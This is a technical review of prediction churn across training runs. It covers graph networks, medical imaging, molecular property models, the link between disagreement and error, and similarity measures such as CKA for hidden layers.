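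Central nodes are also easier to classify, which explains much of their stability. In many cases, normalised churn and churn among wrong nodes were nearly constant across the groups. Suppose the networks are 95% accurate on central nodes and 80% accurate on peripheral ones, and normalised churn is 0.2 in both groups. If the two runs have equal error rates, churn is 0.2 × 2 × 5% = 2% among central nodes and 0.2 × 2 × 20% = 8% among peripheral ones. Churn is then four times as high among peripheral nodes, although it is the same fraction of the maximum that the error rates allow in each group. Peripheral nodes may be harder to classify because they have fewer neighbours to draw information from.

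Churn also differed a lot between classes, but the differences shrank once the researchers accounted for accuracy. Classes with few examples were no less stable than large ones.

Pubmed was an exception in several experiments. Klabunde and Lemmerich could not find a single property of the dataset that explains this, so their findings may not carry over to every new graph.

### Which neighbours the runs rely on

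Roth and Liebig (2023), in *Distilling Influences to Mitigate Prediction Churn in Graph Neural Networks*, examined whether different runs rely on the same neighbours. They trained three-layer GATs from five sets of starting weights. For each node, they measured how much its output changes with small changes in each neighbour's features, and scaled these scores to add up to 1. To compare two runs, they divided the difference between each neighbour's two scores by their average. A neighbour with a score of 0.6 in one run and 0.2 in the other has a difference of 100%, and the maximum is 200%.

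The average difference ranged from 49% on CiteSeer to 105% on Computers. It was about as large for nodes with stable labels as for nodes with unstable ones, with correlations between −0.03 and 0.05. Roth and Liebig attribute this to redundant evidence for stable nodes. If all the neighbours of a paper are in the same field, it hardly matters which of them the network relies on. They support this explanation by showing that nodes whose neighbours have mixed labels were less stable on all five datasets where they tested this. But the correlations were weak, from −0.06 on CiteSeer to −0.28 on Physics, and nodes with mixed neighbours are probably also harder to classify, which could explain their lower stability instead.

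Their measure also treats small and large scores alike. A neighbour whose score changes from 0.001 to 0.003 has a difference of 100%, although it hardly affects the prediction. The averages may therefore overstate how differently the runs use the graph. Roth and Liebig attribute churn to runs using different features. But if runs differ as much on stable nodes as on unstable ones, these differences alone cannot explain which nodes change their labels.

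Churn was much higher in Roth and Liebig's experiments than in Klabunde and Lemmerich's. On the Computers dataset, it was 46.3%, compared with 9.0% for the earlier GAT. Roth and Liebig deliberately used very small networks, which reached only 65% accuracy on this dataset, and they split the data differently.

### Network design, training labels and accuracy

Klabunde and Lemmerich also trained new sets of networks, changing one setting at a time. They trained 42,000 networks for the experiment on training labels because they repeated it with ten splits of every dataset.

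| Setting | Effect on churn |
|---|---|
| More labelled nodes for training (1% to 60% of all nodes) | Falls along with the error rate, except on Pubmed |
| More units per layer (8 to 256) | Falls, even where the error rate does not |
| More layers (2 to 6) | Rises, almost fourfold on Physics |
| More dropout | Rises slightly on six of seven datasets (GCN) |
| Strong L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights | Falls on five of seven datasets (GCN) |

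The result for depth is hard to interpret because the error rate also rose with depth. The networks probably lost accuracy because they lacked the techniques that make deep graph networks trainable, such as residual connections, which let information bypass a layer. On Physics, however, churn rose far more than expected from the loss of accuracy.

The researchers then combined the most stable settings: two layers, 256 units, little dropout, strong regularisation and a different optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights). Churn fell on six of seven datasets for GCN and five of seven for GAT, sometimes without any gain in accuracy. The researchers chose these settings using the same datasets, so churn may fall less on a new graph.

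Klabunde and Lemmerich conclude that maximising accuracy almost always also minimises churn. Two studies from 2026 qualify this. Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier (2026), in *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, trained more than 150,000 node embeddings. A node embedding is a list of numbers that an algorithm learns for each node, usually without labels, and a separate classifier can then predict labels from it. With three of the five methods, churn fell as the lists got longer, much as it fell with width in the earlier study. Normalised churn showed no such trend for most methods, which suggests that much of the improvement came from higher accuracy. The length with the lowest churn was frequently not the most accurate, because churn could keep changing after accuracy had levelled off, but its accuracy was often within one percentage point of the best.

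The second study concerns knowledge graphs, in which each edge represents a fact, such as which disease a drug treats. In *Link Prediction or Perdition*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) trained seven kinds of model to fill in missing facts, including a graph neural network called RGCN. The standard score for this task depends on how highly a model ranks the correct answer, and it hardly changed between seeds. But for most combinations of model and dataset, two runs gave different top answers to roughly 40% of the queries. These models choose among thousands of possible answers, so two runs can disagree in many more ways than in a graph with six classes.

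Badly performing versions of each model tended to be less stable, but the best versions were not consistently more stable than the middling ones. Choosing a more accurate model therefore seems to reduce churn mainly when the alternative is poor. Méroué and colleagues also found that training with the same seeds on a different type of GPU changed the predictions about as much as using a new seed did. Klabunde and Lemmerich, who did not compare types of GPU, found that repeated runs with the same seed differed much less than runs with different starting weights, and that the GCN's results were identical each time.

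### Comparing hidden layers with CKA

Klabunde and Lemmerich also looked for the layers in which the runs diverge. They compared the runs' hidden layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019).

Let X be a table of one layer's activations in the first run, with a row for each node and a column for each unit. Let Y be the corresponding table for the second run, with the same nodes in the same order. After subtracting each column's average from its entries, one computes

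linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ means squaring all entries of a matrix, adding them up and taking the square root. Each entry of YᵀX compares a unit from one run with a unit from the other, and it is far from zero if their activations rise and fall together, or in opposite directions, across the nodes. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

If each layer has only one unit, linear CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation. Suppose three nodes have activations of 1, 0 and −1 in the first run and 3, −1 and −2 in the second. Then YᵀX is 3 + 0 + 2 = 5, XᵀX is 2 and YᵀY is 14, so CKA is 5²/(2 × 14), or about 0.89.

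Comparing nodes instead of units gives the same score. The matrix XXᵀ records how similar the first run's activations are for each pair of nodes, and YYᵀ does the same for the second run. CKA is high if the same pairs are similar in both runs.

Reordering the units, rotating the activations or multiplying all of them by one number leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others can lower it, even if the next layer compensates and the outputs stay the same. Kornblith and colleagues accepted this sensitivity because a score that no invertible linear transformation could change could not be used to distinguish any two representations once the layer had at least as many units as there were independent inputs.

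In Klabunde and Lemmerich's networks of up to six layers, the first layers were very similar across runs. Similarity generally fell towards the output and varied more between pairs of networks. Networks with more layers were also less similar overall. Exceptions included the GCNs on WikiCS and Computers. The researchers could not explain why the first layers agree so closely despite different random starting weights. A wide layer of random weights may already preserve much of the similarity between inputs, so the first layers could match without having learned the same features. Comparing untrained networks would test this.

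In *On the Internal Representations of Graph Metanetworks* (2025), pairs of ordinary fully connected and convolutional networks with different starting weights had a CKA between 0.9 and 1 at every layer. Pairs of graph metanetworks, which are graph networks that take another neural network's weights as input, were less similar. The comparison used only five pairs per architecture.

Lower CKA does not necessarily mean higher churn. Schumacher and colleagues note that substantially different embeddings can lead to similar predictions, and that similar embeddings can lead to different ones. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, a benchmark for similarity scores such as CKA, add that two models' predictions may differ because of the final classifier rather than the hidden layers. The layer-wise results therefore show where runs differ, but not that these differences cause nodes to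 change labels.

### Geometric instability of node embeddings

Node embeddings have a similar problem. In *The Effects of Randomness on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, Schumacher, Wolf and colleagues (2020) computed 30 embeddings per graph with each of five algorithms and compared where the nodes ended up. Rotating a whole embedding makes no real difference, so they first rotated each pair of embeddings to match as closely as possible.

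The amount of change between runs depended mostly on the algorithm. HOPE, which factorises a matrix and uses almost no randomness, produced nearly identical embeddings every time. With node2vec, LINE and SDNE, the direction of a node's embedding typically differed by more than 20 degrees between runs, and 20% to 80% of its nearest neighbours in the embedding stayed the same, depending on the graph. With GraphSAGE, which randomly samples each node's neighbours in the graph, almost none of the nearest neighbours in the embedding stayed the same.

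For every algorithm except GraphSAGE, the angles between a node and its nearest neighbours hardly changed, so a change of neighbours can be less serious than it looks. The neighbours probably changed because many nodes lie close together in clusters, where a small shift is enough to change which ones are nearest.

The researchers expected central nodes to have more stable embeddings, at least with node2vec, because the random walks it learns from visit those nodes more often. They found no clear relationship between stability and PageRank, apart from a slight one for SDNE on three graphs. This fits the explanation that central nodes keep their labels in Klabunde and Lemmerich's study because they are easier to classify. However, the networks in that study learned from labels, and most of these embeddings did not.

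Classifiers trained on the different embeddings had almost the same accuracy but often labelled individual nodes differently, and how often depended on the classifier. AdaBoost, which combines many simple rules, was nearly deterministic when trained repeatedly on one embedding, but in most cases it gave fewer than 5% of nodes the same label across all 30 embeddings. On a graph of interacting proteins, neural networks and random forests were less than 5% accurate, but their predictions were extremely stable because they kept making the same mistakes.

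### Larger graphs and recent work

Klabunde and Lemmerich studied small networks without residual connections or normalisation, on graphs of at most about 34,000 nodes. Roth and Liebig's GATs had residual connections and still showed high churn, but they were also small.

*Geometric Instability of Graph Neural Networks on Large Graphs* (Morris, Shen and colleagues, 2023) includes tests on ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph of about 170,000 papers. Comparing nearest neighbours on this graph took more than a day, so the paper introduces a faster measure, the Graph Gram Index. The index is the standard deviation, across runs, of the average similarity between the embeddings of nodes that share an edge. Over 30 seeds, GAT was the most stable of four architectures and GIN (graph isomorphism network) the least, both on ogbn-arxiv and on the much smaller citation graph Cora. GCN fell in between, at 1.6%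 on ogbn-arxiv and 4.0% on Cora. Because the index reduces each run to a single average, it can be low even if the embeddings of many individual nodes have moved between runs.

Some recent work reports only how much the overall score varies. *Learning Pseudo-Riemannian Manifolds for Heterophilic Graphs via Graph Signature* (2026) compares three seeds on five graphs, and the average score changes by less than one percentage point on each. Accuracy on one graph, of Amazon products, is about 54%, so two runs with that accuracy could disagree on up to 92% of the nodes.

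## Medical images and molecules: which inputs flip and what reduces churn

In medicine, the test inputs are patients' scans and samples, so churn means a diagnosis can depend on the training run. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks to measure how often this happens. Their main experiment used five datasets and four architectures, with 50 networks for each combination. They used the other 500 to test the effect of network size.

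All the networks started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet. Within each group of 50, only the random starting weights of the final layer differed. Training was deterministic and used one type of GPU per group, so a full change of seed would probably have caused more churn.

To measure agreement on a single patient, suppose that n_c of the M networks predict class c for image x. The chance that two randomly chosen networks agree on it is

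PPA(x) = Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (M(M − 1)).

Adjusted pairwise prediction agreement (APPA) rescales this so that the most even split possible scores 0 and a unanimous vote scores 1. With 50 networks and two possible diagnoses, a 25–25 split scores 0, a 40–10 split scores 0.36 and a 49–1 split scores 0.92. The researchers count an image as unstable if it scores below 1, so the share of unstable images is the ambiguity of the 50 networks.

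By this standard, 1.2% of the blood cell images were unstable for ConvNeXt, and 50% of the breast ultrasounds were unstable for EfficientNetB2. Churn between two networks was much lower, at 0.4% and 10.6% respectively. The table shows the range over the four architectures.

| Dataset | Test images | Error rate | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 3,421 | 0.8–1.3% | 0.4–0.9% |
| Abdominal CT | 8,825 | 4.8–8.4% | 3.7–6.7% |
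| Retinal scans (OCT) | 1,000 | 8.6–14.0% | 4.1–6.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 500 | about 17% | 2.7–4.0% |
| Breast ultrasound | 156 | 11.5–16.1% | 7.1–10.6% |

The unstable images were mostly ones that many of the networks got wrong. But some images, especially X-rays, were misclassified in every run, which made them perfectly stable. Replacing a small EfficientNet with one almost four times as large made more images stable only where it also raised accuracy noticeably, on the retinal scans and the ultrasounds. On the X-rays, the share of stable images changed by only 0.1 percentage points, but 5.2% of images switched between stable and unstable.

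Whether the networks in a group are "equally valid" depends on the statistical test. When Lockfisch and colleagues compared confidence intervals for accuracy, they could distinguish only two of the 1,000 networks from the best one in their group. McNemar's test, which compares two networks image by image, distinguished many more from the best. On the CT test images, only 12% of the other ConvNeXt networks were indistinguishable from the best. The best of 50 networks usually owes part of its lead to chance, which explains some of that gap.

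### Why churn tends to track the error rate

In a task with two classes, if a share p of runs predict class 1 for input x, two independent runs disagree on x with probability 2p(1 − p), as in the formula from Madani and colleagues.

Now suppose that the shares are calibrated, meaning that among inputs for which a share p of runs predicts class 1, a fraction p belongs to class 1. A run is wrong with probability 1 − p on the inputs in class 1 and with probability p on the rest. The expected error is therefore p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p), the same as the expected churn.

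For example, suppose all runs agree on 80% of inputs, and 70% of runs predict class 1 on each of the other 20%. Churn is 0.2 × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 8.4%. If the shares are calibrated, the runs are right about all the stable inputs and 70% of the unstable ones belong to class 1, so the error rate is also 8.4%.

The disagreement rate and the error rate match only on average. In the example, two runs disagree on each unstable input 42% of the time, but a single run is wrong 30% of the time if the input belongs to class 1 and 70% of the time if it belongs to class 0.

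Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, call this match between expected churn and expected error the generalisation disagreement equality. Nakkiran and Bansal had observed it in 2020 for networks trained on separate datasets. They considered a simpler explanation, that every input is either so easy that all runs get it right or so hard that each run guesses at random. Churn would then equal error on every input, but they found many inputs where the two differed. Calibration only requires these differences to cancel out across inputs.

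With more than two classes, churn equals error if the shares are calibrated on average over the classes. If they are not, churn and error differ by at most the calibration error, suitably defined. To test this, Jiang and colleagues trained groups of 100 networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| What differs between runs | Error rate | Churn | Gap (points) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 1.2 | 0.044 |
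| Data only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 1.3 | 0.049 |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 3.0 | 0.098 |
| Data order only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 3.3 | 0.101 |

The gap rises with the calibration error but is only about a third as large. When the runs share their training data, they also share some mistakes, so churn falls slightly below the error rate. The theorem concerns averages over many runs, but in practice a single pair usually gives a good estimate of the error rate, for reasons Jiang and colleagues can't fully explain.

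### When the equality fails

Churn underestimates the error rate if the runs make the same mistakes. If every run in the example above also misclassified the same 4% of all inputs, all of them stable, the error rate would rise to 12.4%, but churn would stay at 8.4%. Churn can also overestimate the error rate. If 90% of the unstable inputs belonged to class 1 instead of 70%, the error rate would be 6.8%.

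The medical networks mostly show the first pattern. Lockfisch and colleagues cite the equality and expect their networks to be calibrated enough for it to hold, but in their X-ray results, churn is less than a quarter of the error rate. The shared pre-training and the small difference between runs are likely reasons. The graph networks in the previous section also had much less churn than error.

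The equality can also fail on data unlike the training set. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. With pre-trained networks, the equality held approximately for most combinations, but it failed when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, and when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs.

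Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, raise a more basic problem with using churn to estimate a model's error on new data without labels. The guarantee that churn equals error depends on calibration on that same data, and checking calibration takes labels, which could be used to calculate the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after reading a draft of the critique.

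Kirsch and Gal also simplify the proof. Expected churn is the error rate the runs would have if the true labels were drawn at random from their own votes. It measures how uncertain the runs are as a group, and matches the real error only if that uncertainty is accurate, or calibrated. In their experiment with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, calibration worsened as they included images with more disagreement, and was worse again on a dataset that mixed in pictures from another source. Yet the gap between churn and error levelled off, so calibration doesn't fully explain why churn tracks error so well.

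### Is variation between runs harmless?

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) makes the best case for not worrying about seeds. Jordan trained a 9-layer ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best run scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the worst. That gap doesn't necessarily mean that some seeds produce better networks.

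To check, Jordan split the test set in half. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average by only 0.02 points on the second, so a seed's advantage barely carries over to images that weren't used to select it.

Errors on different images are also nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were unrelated, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of runs should get both right, and 21.83% did. If errors on all images were fully independent, accuracy would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.145 points, compared with a measured 0.149. The small excess implies that the runs' accuracies on an unlimited supply of similar images would differ by only about 0.033 points.

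Jordan then shows that calibration makes the variation on a finite test set inevitable. With two classes, a run's result on an image has variance e_x(1 − e_x), half the image's expected churn, where e_x is again the share of runs that get it wrong. If the errors are independent, the variance of accuracy on n images is therefore churn/(2n), and calibration turns this into

variance of test accuracy ≈ error rate/(2n).

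At a 10% error rate and 10,000 test images, the standard deviation is about 0.22 percentage points. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks made by regrouping the CIFAR-10 classes, and it predicted the measured spread almost perfectly.

On this view, churn reflects calibrated uncertainty. If 35% of runs label a group of blurred images as cats, about 35% of those images are cats. If runs always agreed, an imperfect training procedure would make the same mistakes in every run. Since no seed is better than another, a developer who picks one at random does not give anyone a worse model.

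The argument has limits. After only four passes through the training data, the real differences in quality had an estimated standard deviation of 0.52 points. For networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary test images but 0.257 on sketches. Some seeds may therefore be better than others for the data a model receives in use.

Churn also matters to individual patients, even when the models are equally good on average. If the first of Jordan's two images were a patient's scan, only 36% of seeds would give the right diagnosis. A patient who gets a wrong diagnosis isn't helped by the fact that other seeds make as many mistakes on other people. Lockfisch and colleagues argue that medicine has stricter standards here than most fields, because patients have a right to consistent, evidence-based treatment. They also doubt that a patient can give informed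 consent to a decision whose basis changes between equally good models.

A developer can detect when a diagnosis depends on the random seed, and this matters even if a seed-dependent mistake harms the patient no more than a consistent one. A single network outputs one label with no sign that other runs would split on it, but training a second or third network can reveal the split. Calibrated disagreement across runs is therefore useful only to someone who trains more than one network.

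Lockfisch and colleagues put this into practice with groups of two, five or ten networks that give a diagnosis only if all members agree, and otherwise refer the case to an expert. The remaining diagnoses were more often correct. They were usually more stable too, though not for two of the architectures on breast ultrasound. The method sends more patients to an expert, and it can't catch the X-rays that every network gets wrong.

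### Molecules: retraining on a different sample

The runs discussed so far mostly shared their training data. Chemists often retrain a model when new laboratory results arrive, and their datasets are small, so predictions can also depend on which molecules are in the training sample. Prastalo and Jablonka measured this cross-sample churn on nine chemistry datasets, including ones for predicting whether a molecule damages the liver (DILI), causes mutations (AMES) or passes from the blood into the brain (BBBP and BBB-Martins). Their standard model was a small fully connected network.

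Two models trained on different samples differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of test molecules. Churn also depends on how the data is split into training and test sets. On BACE, a dataset on enzyme inhibition, it was 12.5%, 16.1% and 18.1% on three splits.

On datasets with unequal classes, molecules from the smaller class flipped more often. In BBB-Martins, where 78% of test molecules enter the brain, churn was 5.2% among those molecules and 18.0% among the rest. With the graph networks, molecules from the smaller class did not flip more often. More training data reduced churn only somewhat. On BACE, churn fell from 18.2% with 200 molecules to 14.9% with 800, but was 16.1% with all 968.

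The effect is larger for a laboratory that tests only the most promising candidates. On AMES, two models' top-ten lists shared, on average, less than one molecule. Yet 89% of the molecules on such lists belonged to the predicted class, compared with 51% of the whole test set. Jordan's point and the objection to it both apply here, because the lists are about equally good but the sample almost entirely determines which molecules the laboratory tests.

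### What reduced churn, and what didn't

Prastalo and Jablonka compared standard training with six alternatives. Three of them average over variation in the network while keeping the data fixed:

- A deep ensemble trains five networks from different starting weights on the same sample and averages their probabilities.
- Monte Carlo dropout runs one network 20 times with random units switched off and averages the results.
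- Stochastic weight averaging averages the weights that one network passes through in the second half of training.

The others also vary the data. Bagging trains each network on its own sample, drawn with replacement from the training pool, and averages the probabilities. The researchers tried it with two and with five networks. Their own method, twin-bootstrap, trains two networks together on different samples and adds a penalty for disagreement:

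loss = error of A on its sample + error of B on its sample + λ · disagreement.

The disagreement term compares the two networks' probabilities p and q on the training examples that either network is currently using. It is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p · ln(p/q), taken in both directions. The final prediction is the average of the two networks' predictions. With λ = 0, the method is bagging with two networks.

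The table gives churn in per cent for one of the three data splits. (The paper describes its main results as averages over all three, but they match this split.)

| Dataset | Standard | Weight averaging | Dropout | Deep ensemble | Bagging, 2 | Bagging, 5 | Twin-bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DILI | 16.8 | 17.3 | 17.8 | 17.0 | 12.8 | 8.4 | 14.1 |
| CYP2D6-Sub | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.4 | 7.3 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
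| Pgp | 10.3 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| BACE | 16.1 | 15.6 | 16.4 | 15.8 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 5.7 |
| TADF | 12.7 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 9.6 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| MOF-thermal | 21.8 | 16.9 | 20.1 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 11.3 | 7.7 |
| BBB-Martins | 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| BBBP | 8.5 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| AMES | 15.2 | 15.1 | 17.0 | 14.6 | 11.2 | 8.0 | 6.9 |

Bagging with five networks reduced churn by 40% to 54% on all nine datasets. Twin-bootstrap reduced churn more on six of them and needs about twice the computation of standard training, while bagging needs five times as much as standard training. The three fixed-data methods clearly reduced churn on MOF-thermal but made little difference or increased it on the other datasets.

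A simple model explains the pattern. Suppose the data sample contributes variance s² to a network's output and the seed contributes r². Averaging K networks trained on the same sample with different seeds reduces only the seed's contribution, leaving a variance of s² + r²/K. Averaging K networks, each trained on a different sample with a different seed, reduces the variance to (s² + r²)/K. If s² is larger than r², as it seems to be here, only the second kind of averaging helps much.

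The comparison also favours bagging because two bagged models train on almost the same data, while two deep ensembles do not. One sample drawn with replacement contains about 63% of the molecules in the pool, but five samples together contain over 99%. A chemist who retrains on new molecules cannot draw both training sets from a common pool, so bagging may reduce churn by less in practice.

Twin-bootstrap lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and by 7.1 points on MOF-thermal. The researchers chose λ = 300 on BACE because it was the largest value they tried that lowered accuracy there by no more than two points. That setting doesn't transfer to other architectures, and it lowered accuracy by 16 points on a graph network trained on BACE. With λ = 10, the graph network's churn fell from 23.0% to 11.1% with no loss of accuracy. Five-network bagging reduced churn by about as much and also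 raised accuracy by 4.5 points.

An option that takes less compute is to leave the model unchanged and identify the predictions likely to flip. Prastalo and Jablonka trained one extra model and ranked the molecules by how unstable their predictions appeared. The top 30% contained 48% to 83% of all flips, depending on the dataset.

### Distillation, co-distillation and anchoring

Twin-bootstrap is one of several methods that train models to give similar outputs. In distillation, the older model stays fixed, and the new one learns to match both the true labels and the older model's probabilities. This suits a company that already has a model in use. In co-distillation, two networks train at the same time, and each learns to match the other's outputs.

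Prastalo and Jablonka compared three versions of co-distillation on 11 datasets, varying how much data the two networks shared. Churn fell by an average of 10.1 points with no shared data, 7.7 with the roughly 40% overlap of twin-bootstrap, and 5.3 with identical samples. They prefer twin-bootstrap because it lost more than five points of accuracy on only one dataset, while the version with no shared data did so on two. A difference of one dataset is weak evidence for a general rule.

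Anchoring, which dates from 2026, is a way of proving that separately trained models will agree, and it involves no penalty. It applies to numerical predictions. If two models have mean squared errors L1 and L2, and their predictions differ by D in mean square, then the average of the two models has an error of

(L1 + L2)/2 − D/4.

Averaging two models that differ a lot can therefore improve them a lot. If neither model's error is more than ε above that of their average, D is at most 4ε. A training procedure whose models can be improved so little by averaging must produce similar predictions every time.

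If any of these methods lowers churn in a two-class task without lowering the error rate, the models share more of their mistakes, and comparing their predictions is less likely to reveal them.

None of these methods requires the networks to work in the same way. The penalties in distillation and co-distillation compare only output probabilities, and the bound from anchoring covers only predictions. Training adjusts the hidden layers to reduce the penalty, but different hidden layers that produce the same probabilities receive the same penalty.

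## Networks that compute the same function with different hidden layers

As the first section noted, two networks can agree on every possible input and still have different hidden layers. This is easiest to prove for a linear network, which leaves out the non-linear rule between layers. With two layers, the first multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights W1 to give the hidden activations, and the second multiplies those by W2 to give the output. Let G be any invertible matrix, meaning that another matrix, G⁻¹, can undo its effect. Then

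output = W2 · W1 · x = (W2 · G⁻¹) · (G · W1) · x.

The network on the right has hidden activations G · W1 · x instead of W1 · x, but its outputs are the same for every x. Because G can be chosen in infinitely many ways, infinitely many hidden layers can produce the same function.

*Learning the identity* (2026) describes how any network's hidden activations can change without changing its outputs. An invertible function transforms the activations between two parts of the network, and the second part begins by undoing it. In practice, this works only if the second part's layers can compute the inverse. In a ReLU network, one can reorder the units or multiply a unit by any positive number and adjust the next layer's weights to keep the outputs the same, but most ways of mixing units would change the outputs.

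### Which changes the similarity scores register

Take a hidden layer with two units, a and b, that are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and let the output be 3a + 2b. Now multiply b by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. The output is 3a + 0.2 · (10b), so every prediction is unchanged. But linear CKA between the old and new hidden layers falls from 1 to

(1 + 10²) / (√2 · √(1 + 10⁴)) ≈ 0.71.

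CKA falls because the two units used to count equally towards the similarity between inputs, and now b dominates it.

Canonical correlation analysis, an older way to compare two layers, finds a weighted sum of the units in each layer so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats this with new sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Since 10b correlates perfectly with b, both canonical correlations stay at 1.

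The table shows the effect of other changes to the same layer. The added and replacement units have the same variance as a and b and are uncorrelated with both. None of the changes affects the outputs if the next layer compensates where necessary. The last change also requires b's original outgoing weight to be zero.

| Change to the hidden layer | Linear CKA | Average canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
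| Swap a and b | 1 | 1 |
| Rotate the activations | 1 | 1 |
| Multiply b by 10 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Add a third unit with outgoing weight zero | 0.82 | 1 |
| Replace b with an unrelated unit | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Swapping hidden units or applying a rescaling that the next layer cancels is a trivial change. Adding or replacing a unit is more substantive because the layer then carries different information, even if the output doesn't use it. Neither CKA nor canonical correlation separates the two kinds of change, because CKA falls after a trivial rescaling and canonical correlation doesn't detect an added unit.

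It is hard to design a score that ignores exactly the trivial changes. Kornblith and colleagues point out that a score which ignores both rotations and the rescaling of individual units must ignore every invertible linear transformation, because each one consists of a rotation, a stretch and another rotation (counting reflections as rotations). They rejected scores of that kind for the reason given in the section on graph networks, and also because scale matters to training. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step, learns fastest along the directions in which the data vary most. Networks trained from different starting weights also tend to agree on the directions of largest variance in their hidden layers.

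A low CKA score is weak evidence that two networks work differently. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers altered several layers of a network to produce CKA scores chosen in advance, while hardly changing the network's behavior.

### When the task determines the hidden layer

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived a formula for every set of weights that gives a two-layer linear network the lowest possible training error. They distinguish four types of solution. In the table, "size" means the sum of squared entries.

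| Type of solution | What it minimises besides the training error | Hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Size of the combined matrix W2 · W1 | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden activations plus size of W2 | Fixed by the training data, up to rotation |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of W1 plus size of W2 | Fixed by the training data, up to rotation |

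All least-squares solutions, including those with minimum weight norm, compute the same function, even on inputs unlike the training data. Two networks can therefore give the same output for every possible input although the data determine one network's hidden layer and barely constrain the other's.

The researchers illustrate this with a task in which a network learns where 16 items belong in a tree of categories. A pea, for example, is alive, a plant and a vegetable. Each item's input is a random list of numbers unrelated to its category. The researchers construct a least-squares solution whose hidden activations, arranged in a grid of units by items, form a picture of an elephant. This solution performs the task as well as any other. In a minimum representation-norm solution, the individual activations look random, but items that are close in the tree have similar activations. In a minimum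 weight-norm solution, the similarities reflect both the tree and the random inputs.

In another simulation, Braun and colleagues moved the weights in small random steps while keeping the training error at its minimum. A linear decoder fitted to the initial hidden layer soon stopped working, although the network still solved the task. They also used linear regression to test how well one network's hidden layer predicts another's, which is a common way to compare networks with each other or with brains. The result depended more on the types of solution than on whether the two networks computed the same function.

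Much of this freedom also exists in non-linear networks. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, then adjusted it until its hidden activations for 1,024 of the images formed a picture of two elephants. The adjusted network gave every training image the same label as before, so churn between the two versions was zero on the training set. Matching labels on the training set is a weaker condition than computing the same function, but they could also greatly change the pattern of similarities between images with transformations that leave the outputs exactly the same.

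They then asked which practical requirements would remove the freedom. Low error on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not, because two networks with the same function give the same output for every input, noisy or not. Noise in the weights, however, can affect the two networks differently. In the two-unit example, the rescaling makes an error in b's outgoing weight affect the output ten times as much, and an error in its incoming weights a tenth as much. If the two layers contributed equally to the squared error before the rescaling, the total for b increases about 50-fold, from 1 + 1 to 100 + 0.01.

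Braun and colleagues prove that, if the noise in each layer is suitably scaled, the solutions most robust to weight noise are exactly the minimum representation-norm solutions. Two networks that solve the same task and are as robust as possible to this noise must therefore have the same similarities between inputs in their hidden layers. Experiments with ReLU networks on MNIST were consistent with this. The researchers made copies with identical outputs by rescaling units, duplicating them or adding units with outgoing weights of zero, and each kind of copy lost accuracy faster than the original when they added noise to the weights.

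The analysis covers which solutions exist, but gradient descent may never reach many of them. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) studies linear networks with many layers. Training on small random batches has roughly the effect of adding a penalty on large gradients. The paper proves that two networks that minimise the error and this penalty together learn the same representation up to rotation and scaling, even if their architectures differ and they receive their inputs in different forms. It leaves open when the penalty correctly predicts the outcome of training. *Learning the identity* examines simple networks that learn to reproduce their input. Training favoured characteristic solutions regardless of the starting weights, although the individual layers often did something quite different from copying. Neither result settles what happens in a large non-linear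 network.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small non-linear networks with almost the same outputs. Each network draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's two coordinates and distance from the centre as input, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel shows its full output within the frame, and plotting a hidden unit's activation at every pixel gives a picture of that unit too.

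The first network comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures at a time and selected the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm then randomly changed the weights and connections of the networks that had generated the selected pictures to produce the next 15. Over many rounds, one line of pictures led to a skull, and the pictures in that line were symmetrical long before they looked like a skull.

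To make the second network, the researchers rearranged the evolved one into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull picture, and the two networks' pictures look identical.

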